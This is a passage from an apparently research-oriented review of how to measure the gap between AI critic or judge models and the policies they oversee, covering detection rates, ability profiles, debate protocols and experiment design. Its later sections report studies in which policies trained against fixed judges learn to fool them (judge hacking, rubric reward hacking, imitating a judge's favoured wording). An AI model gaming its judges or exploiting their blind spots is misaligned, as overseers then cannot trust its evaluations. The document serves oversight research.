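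The other formula can give similar scores to critics that behave in opposite ways. In tests by Zheng and colleagues on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Llama 3 8B scored 13.1 and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 14.3. The Llama model found 42.5% of the errors but wrongly objected to more than 92% of the correct solutions. The Qwen model found only 7.7% of the errors but never objected to a correct solution. Authors can avoid this problem by reporting both rates next to any combined score.

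### Naming the step that went wrong

Some tests ask the critic to locate the mistake as well as detect it, so that the rater doesn't have to find it. Zheng and colleagues collected 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, written by twelve Qwen and Llama models. The critic must name the earliest step that contains an error or say that there is none. Later steps are hard to mark because a step can follow correctly from an earlier mistake. A critic that recognizes a flawed solution but names the wrong step gets no credit, so its score on flawed solutions will usually be lower than its detection rate.

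Reliable labels for where an error occurs are hard to get. Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematics, gave them reference solutions, and kept a solution only if three of them agreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions. The first three annotators had agreed on less than half of the flawed solutions kept from Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four sources.

The annotators also found a faulty step in 3.5% of the solutions with correct final answers on GSM8K and in 51.8% on Omni-MATH. An experimenter who checks only final answers would count any objection to these solutions as a false alarm, even when the critic is right. On hard problems, a critic's false-alarm rate can therefore look much higher than it is.

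A critic can identify the wrong step without understanding the error. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a critic that named the step the annotators had marked in a problem about handshakes, then changed the answer to 22 when the true answer was 12. The paper therefore requires a correct fix as well as the right step. *RealCritic* (2025) likewise scores a critique by the correction it makes possible. Both rules catch lucky guesses, but they also measure the critic's ability to solve the problem. A critic that can explain clearly why a proof fails, but can't prove the theorem, would fail the test and still be useful to a rater.

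### Effects on the rater

The measure closest to the critic's purpose is how much more accurate the rater's verdicts are with the critiques than without them. Saunders and colleagues measured something close to this in the experiment with summaries described in the first section. The people who wrote the deliberately misleading summaries judged whether each reported flaw was valid. Raters reported an average of 0.96 valid flaws per summary with the critiques and 0.62 without them. About the same share of reports was valid in both cases (71% with critiques, 73% without), so most of the extra reports were valid.

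The same experiment shows that the detection rate depends on whose judgments it is measured against. People working alone found something to criticise in 54% of the model's summaries, and people with critiques found something in 78%. Some of the additional flaws were minor, but if the researchers had used unaided people as ground truth, any real flaw that the critic found and those people missed would have counted as a false alarm.

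Asking raters which critique they prefer is cheaper but gives weaker evidence of how well a critic finds errors, because a confident comment about a nonexistent bug can persuade them. McAleese and colleagues found that raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors. They also counted invented bugs, which preferences alone would not reveal. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

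### Generating, discriminating and critiquing

Saunders and colleagues introduced a way to compare three of a model's skills on one scale: answering, judging and criticising, which they call generating, discriminating and critiquing. They measure each skill by the quality of the answers it produces.

The score for generating is the average quality of one answer. For discriminating, the model writes two answers to the same question and picks the one it judges less likely to be flawed. For critiquing, the model also writes two answers but criticises each. A person, or a program if the task allows it, checks whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the answer with the less serious valid criticism is selected. Saunders and colleagues call this selection "best-of-2".

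Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and its two attempts at a question are independent. Both attempts are right 36% of the time and both are wrong 16% of the time. Exactly one is right the other 48% of the time, which is the only case where choosing between them matters.

| How the answer is chosen (invented figures) | Right answer picked when only one is right | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
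| At random, which measures generating | 50% | 60% |
| By the model's judgment, which measures discriminating | 75% | 72% |
| By checked critiques, which measures critiquing | 65% | 67.2% |
| Perfectly | 100% | 84% |

The method compares answers to the same question, so a model gets no credit for merely identifying which questions are hard. It also measures the gap between a model's ability to detect a bad answer and its ability to explain why the answer is bad, which is 4.8 points here.

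In the experiments, discriminating and critiquing both did better than a single answer unless the model couldn't do the task at all. Discriminating did better than critiquing on summaries and on 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the solver sets variables to true or false so that a whole formula is true. It did worse on addition and on RACE, a reading test. A critic has one advantage: because someone checks its claims, it can raise a doubtful objection with little risk. The gap on summaries was about the same for small and large models.

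Saunders and colleagues take the positive gaps as a sign that models may know of flaws they don't put into words. They also offer a more mundane explanation for the summaries, that a model might recognise a careless writer's style and guess that the summary is flawed. In either case, a critic's accuracy at saying "right" or "wrong" doesn't establish the quality of the comments the rater needs.

### A grid of critics and policies

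Saunders and colleagues also tested critics of several sizes on answers from policies of several sizes. People found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15% of the smallest models' summaries and in more than 30% of the best models' summaries. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but their own answers were harder to criticise, even when people had found a flaw in them. On summaries, skill at criticism grew faster with model size than the difficulty of criticising the answers, so larger models were better at criticising their own. The pattern was less clear on the other tasks. The models were also not trained with reinforcement learning, which might teach a policy to hide its flaws.

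A detection rate therefore depends on both the critic and the policy, so it should be reported for each pair of models. The natural way to record it is a grid with a row for each critic and a column for each policy. In this invented grid, every critic has a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Detection rate (invented figures) | Small policy's errors | Medium policy's errors | Large policy's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
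| Small model as critic | 50% | 35% | 20% |
| Medium model as critic | 70% | 50% | 35% |
| Large model as critic | 85% | 70% | 45% |
| Small model trained to criticise | 75% | 60% | 40% |

If the large model is the policy, only the last column matters. A team that had tested the medium critic on the small policy's errors would expect it to catch 70% of the large policy's errors, but it would catch only 35%. The checker in the experiment by Rajput and colleagues, described in the previous section, had a similar drop when the policy was larger.

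The column also gives a capability gap measured in criticism:

criticism gap = policy's detection rate on its own errors − critic's detection rate on the same errors

The medium critic's gap is 45 − 35 = 10 points, and the small trained critic's is 5. A small gap doesn't mean the critic is good, because the policy may be unusually poor at seeing its own mistakes. *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with models that answer questions about sound recordings. Six models served as both policies and critics, and four of them, including the two best critics among the six, were worse at finding errors in their own reasoning than in other models' reasoning. Authors should therefore report both detection rates along with the gap.

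Estimating the detection rate in one cell of the table takes many answers. If the true rate is 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points either way with 200 wrong answers and about 14 with 50. A policy that is wrong 5% of the time has to produce 4,000 answers to supply 200 errors. Using another policy's errors, or planted ones, would measure a different column of the table.

### Whether good solvers are good critics

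The grid would be unnecessary if the solving gap predicted the criticism gap. It might, since a critic that can solve the problem can compare its answer with the policy's.

In the 2024 benchmark by Lin and colleagues, 17 models answered questions from 15 datasets and judged other models' answers to them. Models that solved more tasks also tended to criticise better, and the relationship was roughly linear. The clearest exception was Microsoft's Phi-2, a model of 2.7 billion parameters trained on textbook-like material. It solved 45% of the tasks, against 32% for Meta's Llama 2 7B, but scored 26 for criticism against Llama's 41. Models were better at criticising than solving in mathematics and code, but worse in tasks that depend on small details, such as counting objects. All of these models are now old, and the scoring problem described above makes those in the middle of the range harder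 to compare.

Zhao and colleagues found much the same with 11 newer models, and they describe solving and criticism as "positively related but not equivalent". Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was a fairly good solver but a poor critic. It scored 42.1 overall for criticism, where guessing scores 37.2, and the smaller 3-billion-parameter version scored 46.4. Two of Google's Gemma models solved only a moderate share of the questions but scored about 50 for criticism.

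The third study, *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, compares solving and assessment problem by problem. GPT-4 and GPT-5 attempted 800 problems from the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues and separately looked for the earliest error in the solution supplied with each. On the competition problems of the MATH dataset, GPT-5 assessed 70.5% of the solutions correctly when it had solved the problem itself and 24.6% when it had not. The differences for GPT-4 and for GSM8K were similar in size.

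However, the absolute figures in this study look wrong. On solutions that contained an error, GPT-4 and GPT-5 named the right step only 4.7% to 10.0% of the time. On the same two datasets, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4o named it 70.0% and 54.4% of the time, and that Llama 3 8B named it 42.5% of the time on GSM8K. One cause may be a mismatch in step numbering. The labels count steps from zero, and if GPT-4 counted from one, every correct location would be one too high, but "no error" verdicts would be unaffected. In one of the study's examples, the annotators marked step 2 of a trigonometry solution, and GPT-4 described the same mistake but placed it in step 3. A mismatch would also fit with both models being right on 73% to 97% of the error-free solutions. It can't be the whole explanation, since in another example the annotators marked step 2 and GPT-4 chose step 5. GPT-5's score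 of 30.5% for solving the MATH problems is also suspiciously low, although the benchmark probably contains a larger share of harder problems.

A numbering fault would also undermine the study's main finding. If the models got almost no credit for solutions with errors, then "assessed correctly" mostly means "recognised an error-free solution". GPT-5 solves the easy problems, and the solutions supplied for those problems are also more often error-free, so the relation could arise without any link between solving and criticising. The researchers warn that a problem's difficulty may affect both results.

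A model that solves problems much better than another is probably also better at finding errors, and both broader studies support this. Solving accuracy is a poor predictor of error-finding when the models are close in ability or were trained differently. On the truss problems in the first section, for example, models that differed widely in solving accuracy found errors about equally well.

### Two extra problems out of sixty

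A critic that is clearly the weaker solver may still help. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues described in the first section, the policy solved two more of 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, when it had such a critic. That gain of about 3 percentage points could easily be chance, since the standard error of a score on 60 problems is about 6 percentage points.

Jin and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models, a critic with 3.8 billion parameters and a policy with 14 billion, on GPQA's science questions and on IFEval, which tests instruction following. They also let the policy make up to 16 attempts, counting a question as solved if any final answer was right. Since each revised attempt requires two answers from the policy, a fair comparison is between 16 plain attempts and 8 revised ones.

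| Task | One plain attempt | One revised attempt | 16 plain attempts | 8 revised attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 86.4% |
| IFEval | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 88.1% |
| AIME | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 85.0% |

With the number of answers held equal, revision helped on GPQA and IFEval but not on the AIME problems. The paper's results table gives the critic's own solving accuracy only for AIME, so the only reported gap between critic and policy on GPQA and IFEval is in model size.

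Some of the gains may also come from revision itself. The main results table has no row in which the policy revises its answer without a critique. The closest comparison is a row for the "worst" critiques. Where they could, Jin and colleagues chose critiques that had led the policy to change a right answer to a wrong one. With 16 attempts on IFEval, these critiques still raised the score from 77.8% to 88.0%, compared with 90.8% for ordinary critiques. On GPQA they gave no gain. The content of the critique therefore seems to matter on the science questions, while on instruction-following most of the gain might come from prompting the policy to try again.

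Jin and colleagues then trained policies on the critiques. They kept a critique only if the policy's revised answer was correct and the critique passed a relevance check. This filter requires the correct answers to the training questions, which overseers would lack when the policy is far more capable than they are. The gain on science questions was also unsteady, with average accuracy on 121 held-out questions rising from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then falling to 39.3% by the end of training.

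These experiments measure the critic's usefulness to the policy, and their accuracies can't be converted into a detection rate. A comment such as "check the boundary cases" can help a policy that already has the knowledge to fix its answer, but it gives a rater very little information.

### Critics trained for the role

Training can narrow or reverse the criticism gap without changing the critic's size. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen mathematics model with 7 billion parameters on a large set of solutions in which people had marked each step as right or wrong. The trained model's average score for locating errors was 56.5, compared with 19.9 for the same model without this training and 45.5 for the 72-billion-parameter version. It isn't a full critic, because it only marks steps and writes no comments, but its result is consistent with the results for CriticGPT, which McAleese and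 colleagues trained by reinforcement learning on human ratings of its critiques.

Critics trained to write comments have a more mixed record. The critic that Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned on human critiques was helpful more often than a general model with the right prompt, but much less often than people. Lin and colleagues tested Auto-J, a 13-billion-parameter model trained to evaluate answers, which scored 65.3. It beat the larger GPT-3.5 under two of three prompts, but a critic that always objects would score 68.

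Skill from training may not carry over to harder problems. Another model with 7 billion parameters, from the company Skywork, scored 70.8 on the school problems of GSM8K but only 21.0 on Omni-MATH. The model trained on human step labels fell less steeply, from 68.2 to 44.3. Zheng and colleagues suspect that part of the cause is automatic labeling, which judges a step by how often it leads to the right final answer. Skill can also transfer well to other subjects. CriticGPT was trained on code, but most of the "flawless" answers in which it found errors had nothing to do with code. A trained critic's score on its training subject therefore doesn't show how well it will perform elsewhere, and a team that moves the critic to a new policy or a new kind of task has to measure that cell of the grid again.

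## Describing models whose abilities are uneven

A detection rate averages over every kind of error in the test set. If a critic detects nearly every arithmetic error but rarely detects that an answer omits an important condition, its detection rate depends on how many errors of each kind the policy made. Solving accuracy and general scores have the same problem. An ability profile lists a model's score for each skill, so readers can combine the scores to suit their question or leave them separate.

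### Three meanings of "weaker"

Suppose a policy and a critic have these scores on three skills.

| Skill (invented figures) | Policy | Critic | Policy's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Recalling facts | 70 | 75 | −5 |
| Noticing missing conditions | 50 | 80 | −30 |

The critic is weaker on every skill if the policy scores higher on each one. Decision theorists call this dominance. The critic is weaker on average if the mean of its scores is lower. It is weaker on the skills the task needs if its weighted score is lower, where each weight is the importance of that skill to the task and the weights add up to 1:

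weighted score = *w*₁ × *s*₁ + *w*₂ × *s*₂ + *w*₃ × *s*₃

This critic leads on two of the three skills, so the policy does not dominate it. With equal weights, the critic scores 71.7 and the policy 70. If the task is mostly calculation, with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the policy scores 54 + 14 + 10 = 78 and the critic 36 + 15 + 16 = 67. A small change in the weights is enough to reverse the order. If the other two skills share the remaining weight equally, the models tie when calculation has a weight of about 37%, compared with 33% under equal weights.

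A plain average also has implicit weights. If the experimenter splits calculation into arithmetic and algebra, and each model scores the same on both halves as it did on calculation, calculation counts twice. The policy's average rises to 75 and the critic's falls to 68.75, so the policy is now ahead although neither model has changed.

Dominance is the only one of the three that needs no weights. If the policy leads on every skill, it leads under any weights. If the critic leads on even one skill, it comes out ahead on a task that depends almost entirely on that skill. However, dominance is hard to show. If the policy is truly better on each of ten skills by one standard error of the measured difference, and the errors are independent, it will score higher than the critic on any one skill 84% of the time, but on all ten only 0.84¹⁰, or about 18%, of the time.

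### How much one number captures

Models that are good at one thing are, to a large extent, good at everything else, which makes uneven profiles matter less. Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation was 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for the dimensions underlying benchmark scores. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that explains the most variation between models, then the sum that explains the most of what remains, and so on. The first component explained about half of the variation. Its largest weights were all positive and similar in size, so it works like a general ability score. The second explained barely more variation than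 it would in random data, and the rest looked like noise.

This second component, mentioned earlier in connection with the Epoch Capabilities Index, has high weights on agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weights on video, visual reasoning and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, and GPT-5 was among the five lowest. GPT-5 wasn't a weak model at the time, but it could still score low because this component describes a model's relative strengths and weaknesses after the analysis has removed its general level.

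Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs all the tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them. The benchmark scores look nearly the same either way. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. In the contingent world, a developer who never worked on finding errors may have a critic model with a high general score and a poor detection rate.

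There are still good reasons to keep a single number. It is simple, and two teams that use the same index don't have to agree on a list of skills or on weights. It also leaves less room for selective reporting than a hundred skill scores do, and it often predicts well. Ho and colleagues accept that no single number really captures a model's capabilities, and chose one for simplicity. But their score explained 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks.

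Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *SKILLEVAL*. They had a language model name the skills that 9,523 benchmark questions require, grouped these into 100 skills, and estimated a profile for each of 3,811 models. People who checked a sample agreed that the question needed the named skill in 83.6% of cases. Arda and colleagues then predicted which questions each model would answer correctly and measured the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one.

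For questions that other models had answered during the fitting, a method with one ability number per model reached an AUC of 86.2% and the profiles reached 81.7%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using one number instead of a hundred, because the one-number method also learns a separate difficulty for each question, while the profile method infers difficulty from the question's text. Because it has no learned difficulty for new questions, the one-number method can't make predictions about them. The profiles reached 72.2% on new questions.

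A single capability score predicts best when the models differ greatly in ability. Epoch AI notes that scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly across many years of models, since a model from 2019 and one from 2025 will rank in the same order on almost any test. The correlation may be much weaker among models released about a year apart or less, as many critic and policy pairs are.

### Judges that miss different errors

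*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured profiles on a task close to criticism. For each question, seven judge models chose the better of two answers, one of which contained a planted error. Guessing would be right half the time. There were 523 questions for each of four kinds of error: an invented fact, a reversed logical relation, an overclaim (a cautious statement made absolute) and an omission (an essential condition left out). The table shows the share of correct choices for four of the judges.

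| Judge | Invented fact | Reversed logic | Overclaim | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 99% | 99% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 99% | 99% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67% | 88% | 94% | 95% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is clearly the best of the four overall and GPT-4o-mini the worst, yet Sonnet chose the answer with the omission 14% of the time, compared with 5% for GPT-4o-mini. Across all seven judges, the ranking on omissions was close to the reverse of the ranking on invented facts. A team whose policy model tends to leave out conditions, for instance in legal or medical answers, could choose the wrong critic if it relied on overall accuracy.

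Most of these scores are near the top of the scale, so Li and colleagues also looked at 245 harder questions that at least one judge had got wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro are close in broad ability, but they scored 72.4% and 90.8% on overclaims. When their verdicts were correct, their explanations identified the real error 44.4% and 83.3% of the time. The 95% intervals barely meet for overclaims (59 to 83 and 83 to 97) and overlap widely for explanations (11 to 78 and 50 to 100). Li and colleagues call the explanation measure exploratory. Selecting questions that the judges got wrong also enlarges the differences. On the full set, the two models were only 3 points apart on overclaims.

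A third set of 139 hard questions, built without reference to the judges' mistakes, gives weaker evidence than it seems to. The third-weakest judge overall, Llama 3.3 70B, and the weakest, GPT-4o-mini, scored highest on omissions, at 56.7% and 51.7%, while Sonnet scored 36.7%. But there were only 30 omission questions, and 51.7% is about what guessing would give. A model had also added a small flaw to each correct answer and some true statements to each wrong one, so a judge may have chosen the wrong answer because it read closely enough to notice these additions.

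The study also helps answer whether a small model is weak in the same places as its larger relative, a question left open in the section on size. Li and colleagues added up the differences between two judges' scores across all the conditions they measured. The total was smaller for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, than for the average pair from different families.

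The smaller model's deficit was still uneven. On an external set of answer pairs, GPT-4o-mini matched GPT-4o on knowledge questions (60.7% each) but was 10.8 points behind on reasoning. It was 15.4 points behind when a judge had to choose correctly in both answer orders. On the 245 hard questions, Haiku was behind Sonnet overall but ahead on overclaims (96.1% against 89.5%). Two pairs of models are thin evidence, but they suggest that a smaller model from the same family is not uniformly weaker than the larger one, though it resembles it more than an unrelated model does.

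### A proof that needs one number per model

Some theoretical work on oversight treats ability as a single quantity because its theorems compare the participants' strength. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) study a judge advised by two models (the consultants) that disagree about a question. They propose an alternative to debate called disagreement resolution, in which the consultants look for the specific point that causes their disagreement, and either may adopt the other's answer.

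Each participant has an ability *κ*, and the first assumption is that accuracy without help is an increasing function of it:

accuracy = *f*(*κ*)

Jiang and colleagues also assume that a judge's chance of picking the right side in a dispute is one half when its *κ* is zero and never falls as *κ* rises. They then prove that consultation is guaranteed to help only if the judge's *κ* is below that of at least one consultant. They also prove that disagreement resolution does at least as well as debate for every judge whose *κ* is below some threshold, provided the consultants' confidence is a reasonable guide to whether they are right.

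The first assumption is almost trivial for a single set of questions, since anyone can rank models by accuracy and call the result ability. It becomes a substantive claim when the same *κ* has to hold for another subject, or for judging as well as solving. The paper's results cast doubt on it in both cases.

The two weak judges in the experiments were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B. Without help, GPT-4o-mini scored higher on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions (18.3% to 14.4%), but Gemma scored higher on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test (20.5% to 11.4%). This reversal could be chance, because the second difference is about eight questions out of 88.

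Inferring judging ability from solving ability looks more doubtful. On 101 science questions from GPQA, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma each answered 22.8% correctly on their own, so by the first assumption they have the same *κ*. When they judged debates between the same two consultants on those questions, GPT-4o-mini was right 69.2% of the time and Gemma 46.8%. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

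If abilities are uneven, the first theorem no longer follows. Suppose a judge correctly answers every physics question and 60% of chemistry questions, while a consultant correctly answers every chemistry question and half of the physics questions. On an equal mix, the judge scores 80% and the consultant 75%. The judge is more able by this single measure, yet it would get every question right if it took the consultant's advice only on chemistry.

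The threshold in the other theorem becomes hard to apply, because a judge may be below it in law and above it in physics. Jiang and colleagues in effect deal with this in their experiments by ranking the judges separately on each set of questions. The weakest judges did 6.3 points better on average with disagreement resolution than with debate, while the two stronger ranks did 3.7 and 2.8 points worse. If the ranks change from one subject to another, the better protocol changes too. The experimental comparison doesn't depend on the assumption, since disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 conditions however one defines ability.

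### Why training exposes the weakest skill

The mix of errors is fixed in a test, but it changes during training as the policy responds to the critic's verdicts. Suppose a critic detects 90% of calculation errors, 90% of factual errors and 20% of missing conditions, and the policy starts with 100 errors of each kind. The overall detection rate is initially (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2)/3, or 67%.

Suppose training then removes exactly the errors the critic catches. That leaves 10, 10 and 80 errors in the three skills, so the detection rate on the remaining errors is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 34%, even though the critic is no worse than before at any of the skills.

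| Invented figures | Calculation errors | Factual errors | Missing conditions | Detection rate | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 100 | 100 | 67% | 100 |
| After removing the caught errors once | 10 | 10 | 80 | 34% | 66 |
| After removing them twice | 1 | 1 | 64 | 22% | 51 |
| Caught errors replaced by missing conditions | 30 | 30 | 240 | 34% | 198 |

A falling detection rate doesn't by itself mean that oversight is failing. In the second and third rows, the policy makes fewer errors and fewer get past the critic. The last row has the same mix as the second, but the policy has replaced errors that lower its reward with errors that don't, and the critic misses twice as many errors as it did at the start. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes this danger more generally. Training reinforces wrong answers the checker accepts, so average reward can rise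 while performance on the real task falls.

Experiments confirm that a fixed judge can lose much of its detection rate in this way. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter policy on school mathematics, with rewards from a judge that could not see the correct answers. Between the start of training and steps 101 to 150, the detection rate fell from 55% to about 1% for a judge with 1.5 billion parameters, from 74% to 14% for one with 3 billion, and from 84% to 53% for one with 7 billion.

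On new problems, the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 9% under the smallest of these judges and stayed at 33% under the largest. Training on the correct answers gave no detectable gain for this policy either, so the lack of improvement isn't due to the judge, though the fall probably is. Wang's rates don't separate kinds of error, so they can't show whether the errors moved towards a particular weak spot.

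A single figure for the gap was a poor guide to how soon a judge was fooled. Wang measured the gap as how far a judge's skill at telling right solutions from wrong ones exceeded its policy's skill at solving. In both comparisons that Wang had chosen in advance, the judge with the larger gap was fooled sooner, in one of them 3.5 times sooner. How badly a judge was fooled was more closely related to its own skill than to the gap, but twelve pairings are too few to tell which explains it.

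*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) comes closer to testing the effect of an uneven profile. Yue and Vance trained policies with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know". A policy trained with a lenient judge learned to answer everything, so the researchers raised the thresholds until the judges accepted only about a third of the untrained policy's answers.

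One judge gave slightly lower probabilities to answers about the capitals of states that no longer exist. It gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being correct for the Roman Republic, just below the 0.98 threshold. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered twelve questions about such capitals among 750 training questions, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model refused to answer for 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it could name before training, none of which had appeared in the training questions. It still named the capitals of present-day states. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to give.

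Strictness explains part of this. When a grader used the correct answers but also rejected some at random, so that the policy abstained as often overall, the policy lost 50% of the capitals. To isolate the rest, Yue and Vance copied another judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on the twelve answers. The policy refused 31% of the unseen capitals when the grader rejected none of the twelve, 85% when it rejected four and 97% when it rejected all of them. The overall abstention rate hardly changed, so it would not have revealed the loss. A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent the loss, because the judges shared the doubt.

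The judge's weakness here was false alarms on one kind of question. The results are more reassuring for wrong answers that a judge accepts, as in the invented example. On training questions, judges accepted their own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was 3 points. The policies had mostly memorised individual mistakes, which don't generalise to other questions.

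The form of an answer did carry over to new questions. When a grader rewarded long answers, the policy gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A weak spot therefore seems to spread when the policy can recognise it from the kind of question or reproduce it in the form of its answers. In the invented example, the policy could leave out conditions when answering any question, so those errors would probably spread, but a wrong date that the critic happened to believe probably would not.

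*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a weak spot of this second kind. An automated loop for improving agents raised a judge's score from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating wording the judge favoured, although nothing in the loop's history hinted that the judge was sensitive to particular words. Making the judge's written instructions more precise over six rounds did not solve the problem.

The weak spot can also be in the instructions. The 2026 paper *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a medical model trained with a strong judge that marked answers against a rubric, a list of points a good answer should cover. Three frontier models then compared the trained model with the original. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The rubric rewarded complete coverage and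 did little to penalise padding, irrelevance or drifting from the facts. The judge's detection rate in training is close to zero for errors that the rubric leaves out, however well it would find them if asked.

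## Choosing, measuring and reporting the gap in an experiment

The example for the whole procedure is an invented retail company. Its policy model turns staff questions, such as what the Leeds shop earned in March, into database queries. Human raters accept or reject the queries, and the company trains the policy further on their verdicts. The company's researchers have also fine-tuned a smaller critic on old query reviews and want to know whether the critic's comments would help the raters.

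They have 1,000 test questions, and two analysts have agreed on the right result for each. They run every query on two copies of the database with different sales records, because a wrong query can return the right total by luck.

### State what the gap must predict

Before testing anything, the researchers write down their question and a decision rule. The question is whether raters will make fewer mistakes about this policy's queries when they have this critic's comments, both now and after the next round of training. The rule is to use the critic if a rater who follows every comment would make fewer mistakes than one who accepts every query.

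The rule requires the critic's detection rate and false-alarm rate on this policy's queries. The next round of training will change which errors the policy makes, so the researchers also need the detection rate for each type of error. They will report compute, a general score and solving accuracy so that other teams can compare results, but won't use these measures to make the decision.

A measure that seems relevant may predict very little. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a stronger model wrote an answer and also played the critic, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The last column gives the change in the judge's score when a critic took part, compared with when the judge heard only from the answer's author. The score averages the judge's F1 on correct answers and its F1 on wrong ones.

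| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Solving gap | Change from adding the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | 8.5 points | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss 120B | gpt-oss 20B | 8.7 points | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | 13.2 points | −0.2 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 31.7 points | +15.7 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0 points | +14.0 |

The first two pairs have almost the same solving gap, but the critic helped one judge a lot and the other hardly at all. The critic's advantage over the judge in telling right answers from wrong ones predicted the benefit better, but the paper presents this as a hypothesis because it has only five pairs.

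Writing the rule first also stops researchers from choosing whichever measure fits their results. Wang, whose experiments trained small policies against frozen judges, screened eight possible predictors of how badly a judge would be fooled. The best predictor had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the outcome, against 0.76 for the judge's AUC, which measures how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones. Wang then fixed the choice and tested it on three new judges. It ordered two of the three pairs of judges correctly, while AUC ordered all three correctly. Three judges are too few to show that AUC is better, since a random predictor would order them perfectly one time in six.

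### Choose several critics and policies

With one critic and one policy, the researchers couldn't tell whether a result came from the size of the gap or from something peculiar to that critic. Wang addresses this by including pairs with similar gaps but different judges. In two such pairs, the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers rose 30% of the way from its starting value to 100%, after about 14 training steps in one pair and about 45 in the other.

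An experiment also needs critics of similar size from more than one model family. Wang trained the same policy against three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters. By training steps 101 to 150, the Qwen judge had moved 37% of the way to accepting every wrong answer, the Llama judge 67% and the OLMo judge 85%.

The company's researchers therefore test three critics on two versions of the policy. The critics are the fine-tuned model, the same model before fine-tuning, and a model from another developer. The policy also reviews its own queries. The figures below are for the fine-tuned critic and the current policy.

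Training experiments also need repeated runs. In Wang's four runs of one pairing, the judge was halfway to accepting every wrong answer after 88, 90 and 51 steps in the first three runs, and had not reached that point by step 150 in the fourth. A team that had done only the third run would have thought this judge much easier to fool than it was in the other three.

### Check that the critic can follow the task and still has room to fail

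If a critic is too weak to understand its task, a low detection rate measures a failure to follow instructions, and a slightly better or worse critic would score about the same. If a critic already finds every error in the test, a more able one can't score higher. Engels and colleagues describe these flat regions at both ends of the relation between general ability and skill at a game.

To check the lower end, the researchers make a pilot set of 60 queries. Half contain a glaring error, such as selecting the wrong year, and half are simple and correct. The critic objects to 29 of the 30 bad queries and 1 of the good ones, so it understands the task. A much smaller candidate model approves 58 of the 60 queries, so they drop it. Wang applied a similar test before training against new judges, requiring an AUC of at least 0.60, where guessing gives 0.50.

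The upper end is easier to overlook because the results look good. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had five models audit another model's work on 19 compliance tasks, varying how much detail the auditors saw about the steps that model claimed to have taken. The evidence against a wrong answer was always visible, and the auditors found nearly all the errors under every condition. But more elaborate accounts made some auditors more willing to reject answers, which changed their false alarm rates. An experimenter who recorded only detection rates would have concluded that the presentation made no difference.

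A ceiling effect can also hide a difference in training. Wang wanted to know whether a judge smaller than the policy would be fooled more than one of equal size. The equal-sized judge had already moved 96.5% of the way to accepting every wrong answer, so the smaller one had almost no room to do worse.

If the critic is at the ceiling, the experimenter needs harder errors. If it is at the floor, the experimenter needs clearer instructions, an easier task or a more capable critic.

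### Measure, then read the figures together

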